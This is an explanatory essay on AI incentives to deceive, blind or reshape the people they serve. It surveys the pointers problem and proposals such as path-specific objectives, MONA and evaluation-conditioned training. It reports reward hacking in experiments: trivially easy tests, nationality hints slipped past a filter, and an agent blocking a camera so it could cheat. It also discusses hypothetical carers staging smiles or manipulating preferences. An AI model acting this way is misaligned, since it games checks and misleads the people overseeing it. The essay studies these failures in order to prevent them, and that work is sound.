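The main reason to separate the two incentives is that people can check beliefs against facts, but have no agreed way to check basic preferences. Suppose Ana is 95% sure that her father is well whenever she sees a smile, but a doctor finds him ill half of those times. She has been misled. If she instead stopped minding whether he was ill, no examination could show that she was wrong to do so. Helping someone mind less is also not always bad, since grief counselors do this for people whose loss nobody can undo.

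Checking beliefs against the facts works only if someone can discover the facts, and some opinions, such as political ones, mix factual claims with values. Even so, a better test of the facts can reduce belief corruption without settling what people ought to want.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the AI's incentive to control people's preferences, which avoids having to decide which preferences are right. An AI without that incentive may still change preferences by accident, so the approach is safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that this may be roughly true of political beliefs, since most people can think independently while others try to influence them in many directions, but they have no general way to prove that preferences are stable.

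## Hidden variables that correspond to nothing in the world

A doctor can show that Ana is wrong about her father's health because there is a fact about how healthy he is. The latent objective relies on such facts, but a person's world model may contain variables that have no true values.

### The happiness of ghosts

Wentworth raises the problem in *The Pointers Problem* with the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Tomas wants the ghosts of his ancestors to be happy and, like Ana, would not settle for believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for him.

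Wentworth calls it a "type error" to talk about values being satisfied outside the model that defines them. In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it needs a number. Tomas's utility function takes the state of his ancestors' ghosts as an input, and nothing in the world corresponds to that state. Many other hidden variables do correspond to something in the world. Even an alien with a very different world model could recognize the pattern that people call a tree, because examining one tree reveals something about others.

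The estimate objective can be computed even when the hidden variable describes something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Tomas's utility is 10 if the ghosts are happy and 0 if they aren't. He thinks they are happy with probability 0.6, or 0.9 if he hears that someone has burned incense for them. Hearing this raises his expected utility from 6 to 9, even if no one burned any. The latent objective has no value with or without the report.

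In a 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that the example has to be harder before it shows a real difficulty. If ghosts are one of many things Tomas cares about, an AI can ignore them. Ghosts that don't exist are neither happy nor sad, so their term in his utility function is the same under every policy and cancels out when policies are compared.

Now suppose that ghosts are central to Tomas's morality, and he says he should be honest, work hard and not murder his relatives because the ghosts would want it. Even then, his beliefs and values may already determine how he would respond if he learned that there are no ghosts. An AI that can infer this response can act on the values he would have afterwards.

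In the hard case, Tomas doesn't trust his own response. He would eventually find something to believe, but he has no confidence now that it would be good. Demski describes three ways he might react:

- He keeps his values and drops only the explanation that involved ghosts.
- He drops every value that he explained by ghosts, which leaves him with such things as pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- He tries to keep what he would have come to value anyway and to drop what his belief in ghosts had distorted.

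An AI could perfectly predict which of these would happen and still not know which one would serve Tomas. Demski considers this the essence of *ontology mismatch*, in which the valuer's hidden variables have no clear counterpart in the AI's world model. Probably few people's values depend so heavily on one belief, since most parents would keep protecting their children whatever they learned about ghosts.

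### Depression as one cause or several

Demski's other example is a much more respectable concept. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden cause, but Demski notes that many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose Ana's father becomes depressed. In Ana's model, depression has an arrow to each of three symptoms: poor sleep, exhaustion and low mood. The carer's model has no variable for depression, only a loop in which each symptom makes the next one more likely the following day:

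poor sleep → exhaustion → low mood → poor sleep

Both models can explain why people with one symptom tend to have the others. Ana's is shorter and quicker to use, which is a good practical reason to include a hidden variable but doesn't show that the variable exists.

The models make different predictions about interventions. If the carer improves the father's sleep, its own model predicts that the whole loop will weaken. Ana's model predicts that he will be as depressed as before, because it treats poor sleep as an effect of depression. The carer therefore knows more about how to help him, but it has no variable to which it can apply Ana's utility function. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. An AI that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, while one that uses its own may have nothing to put into the person's utility function.

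Demski warns against two responses. The carer could try to convince Ana that the depression is cured, perhaps by coaching her father to sound cheerful on the phone, but this again optimizes Ana's estimate. Or the carer could adopt Ana's model and search for a treatment that removes the single cause. If the loop is the better model, the carer would then neglect her father's sleep, which it could have improved.

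### Translating between the two models

Wentworth proposes looking for whatever in the AI's model corresponds to the person's variables and having the AI pursue the translated goal. De Blanc had already worked out a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions.

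De Blanc's program looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and another map in the opposite direction. It chooses the pair that best allows each model to predict what the other says about the results of actions and about what the agent will see. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, the translated utility is

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) U_old(t).

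In the best of ten runs, the map matched the two ends of the corridor exactly and split the middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

The same formula gives a worse result for depression. Suppose Ana thinks that a depressed person has each of the three symptoms with probability 0.9 and anyone else has each with probability 0.1. Her prior probability of depression is 0.5. A simple translation would use her model's probabilities for each combination of symptoms, with a utility of 10 for no depression and 0 for depression.

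| Symptoms present | Probability of depression | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.99 |

If Ana's father has all three symptoms, the carer could give him a sleeping pill at night and a stimulant in the morning. Suppose these remove two symptoms but leave his mood as low as ever. The translated utility then rises from almost 0 to 9. If Ana knew about the pills, she would say that they had only masked the symptoms and that he was still almost certainly depressed.

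This translation is therefore also an estimate. It is the utility Ana would expect if she had a complete list of her father's symptoms but didn't know what had caused them. It is harder to exploit than her ordinary estimate, because a cheerful voice on the phone doesn't change the symptoms in the carer's model. But the carer still has an incentive to produce symptoms that would make Ana think her father is healthy when he isn't.

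De Blanc's method would detect a problem here, because the two models predict different results from treating the symptoms, but it would still return the best map it could find. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI should then fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. Designers could have the AI stop when the mismatch is too large, but they would still need another way to decide what it should do for Ana.

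### When a translation is certain to exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one reasoner can be sure that another has a counterpart to a given hidden variable. They assume that both reasoners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each has a hidden variable that fully explains how the two parts are related. The first reasoner's variable Λ is then certain to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's may be, exactly when it meets two conditions:

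- *Mediation:* P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy:* Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

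Redundancy is necessary because the second reasoner could use X₁ itself as the explanatory variable. Λ can then be a function of that variable only if X₁ alone determines Λ. The same argument applies to X₂.

The result also holds approximately, with the error measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. Seeing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. In Ana's model, knowing only whether someone sleeps badly leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether they are depressed. Her concept of depression is far from meeting the redundancy condition, at least when the two parts are single symptoms. The happiness of ghosts is even further from meeting it, because nothing Tomas observes determines whether they are happy.

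A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, described in *Condensation*, compares hidden variables to notebooks at an information desk. A clerk has to fetch every notebook that bears on a visitor's questions, so it saves effort to put facts that several answers share in a notebook of their own. Eisenstat proves that people who organize the same information almost as efficiently as possible will have roughly equivalent notebooks, and so can translate between them. This is encouraging for useful everyday concepts, but a person's values may depend on concepts that organize the evidence badly, which the theorem doesn't cover.

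The reviewer who found *The Pointers Problem* less than novel suggests another way to make translation possible, which is to attach utility to a loose outline of the world. Every detailed theory the person considers must fill in this outline. If ι(s) is the outline's description of a detailed state s, and r gives the utility of each state in the outline, then the utility of s is r(ι(s)). Ana's outline might specify only that her father has some condition that makes him miserable and can improve, which fits both the single cause and the loop. However, the outline can never change. If Tomas's outline includes ghosts, every theory he can consider must contain something that fills the role of ghosts.

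### Trusting another judge

Demski doubts that the valuer should want translation. Ana needs to believe that the carer's estimates of her father's depression are robustly correlated with how depressed he really is, where "really" refers to the variable in her own model. The carer doesn't need to share that model. We can call this standard *trusted tracking*. Correlation with Ana's own estimates is not enough to meet it, because the carer could achieve that by fooling her.

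A person can trust someone else's estimate more than their own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology and sound views on the philosophy of mind, and who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better therapies and drugs. Suppose Ana thinks that she recognizes depression correctly 80% of the time and that the psychiatrist does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree about a case that she had considered equally likely to go either way, the probability that the psychiatrist is right is

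(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19/0.23, or about 83%.

Ana should therefore defer to the psychiatrist, even if the psychiatrist's theory is too complicated for her to follow. A carer that used such a theory could treat her father's sleep and still serve her values by her own standards. This avoids both bad solutions and gives Ana a reason to accept the carer's model, which translation alone does not.

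It is weaker when the variable doesn't exist. Demski accepts that there may then be no objective truth to track, and leaves people to decide what makes one model of the variable more accurate than another. Ana's standards work fairly well because they include whether patients recover. Tomas might be just as confident in a medium his whole community respects, and an AI that met his standards would serve the medium's opinions about ghosts.

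Trusted tracking also relies on an estimate, in this case Ana's estimate of how reliable the carer is. A carer that gains by being trusted has a reason to look more reliable than it is. Demski points out that people can examine an AI's design as well as its results, which makes it harder for the AI to fool them this way. The remaining difficulty is turning the standard into an objective that doesn't reward an AI for gaining unearned trust.

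### Giving up the variable

The last option is to drop the variable and ask the person to reconsider what they want. In January 2025 Wentworth argued that most goals make sense only if the world contains certain patterns. A farmer may want his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order, but if who pecks whom runs in a circle, there is no third place. He can try to create a pecking order, or he can return to why he wanted the hen to be third and pursue that directly.

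Wentworth adds that a pattern still exists after a more detailed theory explains it. A gas has a temperature even though its molecules explain everything it does. Similarly, people with most of the symptoms of depression may form a distinct group even if no single cause produces the symptoms, and Ana can still want her father to leave that group. This is a good reply to the ordinary depression example. It helps less in Demski's version, where people can only understand depression as a single cause, and it doesn't help Tomas at all.

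Tomas has to go back to his reasons, which may not settle the matter. If he honored the ghosts out of love for his family, he can keep the love. But if he valued his family because of the ghosts, he has to choose among the three responses Demski describes. An AI that helps him choose can influence the outcome. He would be easiest to satisfy if he gave up most of his values, so the AI's incentive to change his preferences is especially strong here.

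Demski also considers avoiding the question by having an AI follow whatever policy people expect to do good, without tracking any particular variable. This approach openly relies on an estimate and has the same weaknesses as asking people to rank the AI's possible actions.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, which develops Wentworth's later view, gives some reason to think that Tomas's choice need not be arbitrary. It argues that a person's values, like a fictional character, don't correspond to a physical object, but people can still discover things about them and be wrong about them. People learn about their values from the stream of reward signals in their brains. Someone who thinks they value power, and then feels unexpectedly squeamish about hurting others to get it, has learned about values they already had. Tomas could likewise discover that he had valued honesty all along for reasons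 unconnected with ghosts.

This works only if a consistent set of values explains most of a person's reward signals, which the essay acknowledges is an empirical question. One reader replied that other people sometimes influence the reader's own values, and that it isn't always clear to the reader afterwards whether to endorse the change. If an AI told Tomas that there were no ghosts and then helped him decide what to care about instead, he might find it just as hard to tell whether he had discovered his values or acquired them from the AI.

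## Objectives and training methods that aim at the hidden variables

Ana's case is easier than Tomas's because there is a fact about her father's health for an AI to aim at. Researchers have proposed several ways to make an AI aim at such facts rather than at people's opinions of them. Each removes only some of the incentives to mislead Ana.

### Maximize the AI's own expectation

The most direct proposal has the carer choose the action a with the highest value of

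E_AI[U(L) | do(a)],

where the probabilities are the carer's own and U is Ana's present utility function. Staging a picture then gains nothing by itself, but the carer may still mislead Ana to influence what she does, or withhold information for her own good, as the assistant in Emmons and colleagues' CUDA example does.

This helps Ana only if the carer's beliefs about her father are accurate. Under Demski's standard of trusted tracking, the carer could use any estimator that Ana has good reason to trust. Designers then have to choose an estimator, and they may be tempted to test each one by whether it agrees with Ana.

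Suppose Ana's father is well half the time. One estimator predicts what Ana would conclude from the picture, and her conclusion is right 80% of the time if the pictures aren't made to mislead her. Another estimates whether he is well from his temperature, sleep and appetite. It is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those in the pictures.

| Estimator | Agrees with Ana, honest pictures | Agrees with the facts, honest pictures | Agrees with the facts, staged smiles |
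|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the picture | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Reads vital signs | 74% | 90% | 90% |

Choosing the estimator that agrees more with Ana selects the one that is less accurate and easier to fool. The target therefore has to be how well the estimates correlate with the facts, and that correlation has to hold whatever the carer might do to raise the estimate. To check this, Ana needs some cases in which a doctor examines her father, including some where someone has tried to fake the evidence.

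*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same principle to a "Scientist AI" that answers questions and has no goals of its own. Its answers should reflect whether X is true more than whether someone would say X. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this design. Most sources appear in the training data as claims, such as "this newspaper reported on this date that x". Only direct measurements, computed results, proofs and hypotheses appear as the bare statement "x". If Ana asks whether her father is well, the system treats his health as a hypothesis and the carer's cheerful messages as events to explain.

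Training rewards the system, called the Predictor, for fitting a fixed set of data. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone acts on an answer, so an answer gets no extra reward for comforting Ana.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose hidden goals make it dangerous. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training favors that pattern. One assumption, which they argue for but don't prove, is that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training could produce.

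Bengio and colleagues list requirements for separating claims from facts but do not provide an algorithm that meets them. They also judge safety by what the available data support, so an honest Predictor can be as wrong as Ana if the data contain no sign that a picture was staged.

Friedl and colleagues add that their impossibility results apply to systems like this one. A network could learn that "x" means "an instrument would record x", which fits the measurements in its training data as well as the literal meaning does, as long as the instruments work. Removing the reward for pleasing people is an improvement, but it doesn't determine which meaning the network learns.

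### Serve the person as they are now

The carer could check Ana's current preferences before each decision and serve only those, which would remove the direct reward for changing them.

The weakness of this design is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means starting plans and later undoing them. Suppose that on odd days Ana wants her father to sleep downstairs, because it is safer, and on even days she wants him to sleep upstairs, because he prefers it. A day in the room she currently favors adds 3 points, and a move subtracts 2 by either standard. He starts upstairs on day one. A carer that considers only the present day gains a point by moving him, so it moves him every day. After ten days, he has had five good days and ten moves by each standard, which gives a score of 5 × 3 − 10 × 2 = −5. Leaving him upstairs would have scored 0 by the odd-day standard and 30 by the even-day standard, so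 moving him was worse by both.

Demski replies that such an AI is only as inconsistent as the person it serves. That is reasonable in the bedroom example, but one reader pointed out that a much more capable AI can do far more damage with the same inconsistency.

Designers could instead have the carer always serve the preferences Ana has when she first switches it on. This makes its plans consistent, but can lock her preferences in, as with the AI that keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that updating the preferences from time to time may not help, because the carer may already have kept Ana's preferences from changing, so she will ask for the same things again.

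Demski objects that time travel would undermine a design that serves the present person. If the carer could send a message into the past, it could change what Ana wants now, so it would again have an incentive to manipulate her. The design is therefore safe only if the AI can't affect the preferences it refers to. One reader suggested that the AI could record those preferences before it considers any plan, so that no plan could alter the record. This seems to work for ordinary planning, though the reader admitted it leaves unclear what such an AI would believe about time travel.

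The objection has more force against goals that refer to idealized people. Suppose designers tell an AI to do whatever people would recommend after very long reflection. If those imagined people think about the AI in enough detail, its behavior affects their conclusions, so the AI may have a reason to manipulate them. Demski thinks designers might reasonably assume that time travel is impossible, but doubts that the general problem has a perfect solution.

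### Cut the causal path through the person

The *path-specific objectives* of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ignore any benefit that an action gains by influencing certain parts of the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. People's political beliefs are an example. If Z is the delicate part, an action's score is

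E[U | do(a), Z = Z_default],

where Z_default is how Z would have developed under some default action.

In the main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is slow and earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. The delicate variable is the person's position, which the objective holds fixed when scoring a plan.

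| Plan | Reward | Score with the person's position held fixed | Reward if pushing costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | 0 | −1 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, even though nobody has told it that pushing is bad. If the person falls into the river by accident, the second agent updates its view of the world and takes the short path.

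Ana's beliefs and preferences could also be treated as delicate variables. In the example of the treatment she would stop if she knew about it, hiding it scored 8 and telling her scored 5. If the default is to say nothing, both plans score 8, and if the default is to tell her, both score 5. Either way, the carer gains nothing by hiding the treatment or by telling her about it.

Cutting this path also does not remove the need for a good objective. If the carer's score were just Ana's belief, holding her beliefs fixed would give every action the same score, and the carer would have no reason to treat her father. The score has to depend on his health by some route that does not pass through her.

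Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in the topics they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop their drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Demski objects that the AI plans for a world that can't exist. Suppose the AI must treat its creator, Sally, as immune to its influence, when she is actually as easy to persuade as Ben, who is in the same room. If the AI urges everyone to leave, it will plan as though only Ben will go, and might order a taxi with room for only one passenger. Replanning after each step, as the ice-cream agent does, limits this kind of mistake, but doesn't help when the first step is irreversible.

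The choice of default is another difficulty. If people adopted whatever values the AI suggested, their values might have no natural course. Demski points out that the AI would then serve a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it was to suggest each one.

Designers also have to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly a moral question. They can't in general use experiments to determine the path-specific effects beyond a single step, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

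### Limit what feedback can reward

Designers can also train a new model after each round of feedback, so that no model benefits from ratings given by people it has already influenced. Anthropic trained an early assistant this way, though to improve the training data rather than to prevent manipulation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests a related precaution of having one person talk to the model and another evaluate it.

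Both measures remove a model's incentive to win people over to improve its later ratings. Neither prevents the model from fooling the evaluator about the work under review, and a persuasive falsehood may also persuade the second person. Mistaken ratings from one round also affect the next model's training. Accounting for what the evaluator could see can correct some of those ratings, but only where the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

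Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training rewards an AI. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this prediction without seeing what the action actually leads to.

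Suppose Ana's carer tells her on Monday that her father always looks gloomy in photographs. On Tuesday he is ill and unsmiling, but because of that remark she worries less. Ordinary training rewards Monday's remark for Ana's approval on Tuesday, whereas MONA rewards it only according to what the overseer thought of it on Monday. But MONA doesn't help if the carer stages a smile and Ana approves at once, because the deception then takes only one step.

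Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action.

They compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same feedback for both:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.
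- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model did not, and scored about as well as possible without that information.
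- **Blocking a camera.** An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the task. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version of the camera task, based on data the original researchers released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent cheated in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

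Those results used an overseer with perfect judgment. When Heath replaced it with a learned model of approval, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath also notes that an agent has little opportunity to cheat if it fails at almost everything. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

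In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of a model went on to make. The hints about nationality returned, because they influenced that decision and so earned approval. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan seems good in advance, which means the agent can't learn excellent plans that nobody understands. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

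A short horizon also does not reliably protect people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that an AI that maximizes the ratings a person gives at each moment will change that person's preferences if doing so raises the long-run average reward and the AI's horizon is long enough. But a short horizon makes clickbait attractive, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

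### Tell the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) leaves the flawed feedback unchanged and describes the flaw to the model. In its arithmetic experiment, a small language model received a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. Each prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a number s between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was wrong, the reward was 1 for classifying the answer as incorrect and s for agreeing with the user.

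If s is spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so the reward does not favor the truth for a model without access to s. A model given s earns more by correcting the user when s is below 1 and by agreeing when it is above 1. The researchers then tested the trained model with s set to 0, a value not used in training.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
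|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures are averages over nine runs. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to follow the description. The other three failed, and the model kept agreeing with wrong answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on articles with a known political slant, which the training data stated, then asked it to write for an unbiased reader. It scored 64.8% on even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when the training data did not mention the slant. The method undid only part of the harm from the biased data, since the same model scored 82.0% before any of this training, though it also refused more requests then.

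These tests are easier than the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. About half the evaluators in the arithmetic task rewarded the truth, and all of them could tell whether a sum was right. Neither experiment tested the hard case, in which every evaluator in training misses the same fact.

Another approach strengthens the evaluation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, from November 2026, trains a second model to expose deception in the full record of an agent's work. When a verifier confirms the second model's claims, training rewards that model and penalizes the agent.

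### How the proposals compare

The table shows what each proposal does about the three main ways of raising Ana's estimate without helping her father.

| Proposal | Fooling | Blinding | Preference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the AI's own expectation of her utility | Pays only if it changes what she does | Pays only if it changes what she does | Pays if her later preferences count |
| Serve her present preferences | Still pays if the score uses her beliefs | Still pays if the score uses her beliefs | No reward for making her easier to satisfy later |
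| Path-specific objective, with her beliefs and preferences delicate | No incentive, but may happen by accident | No incentive to hide facts or to reveal them | No incentive, but drift may continue |
| New model after each round of feedback | Still pays in the work under review | Still pays in the work under review | No reward for influencing later feedback |
| MONA | Pays within one step | Pays within one step | Pays if it wins approval within one step |
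| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | False agreement fell in a simple test, with no guarantee | Not tested | Not tested |
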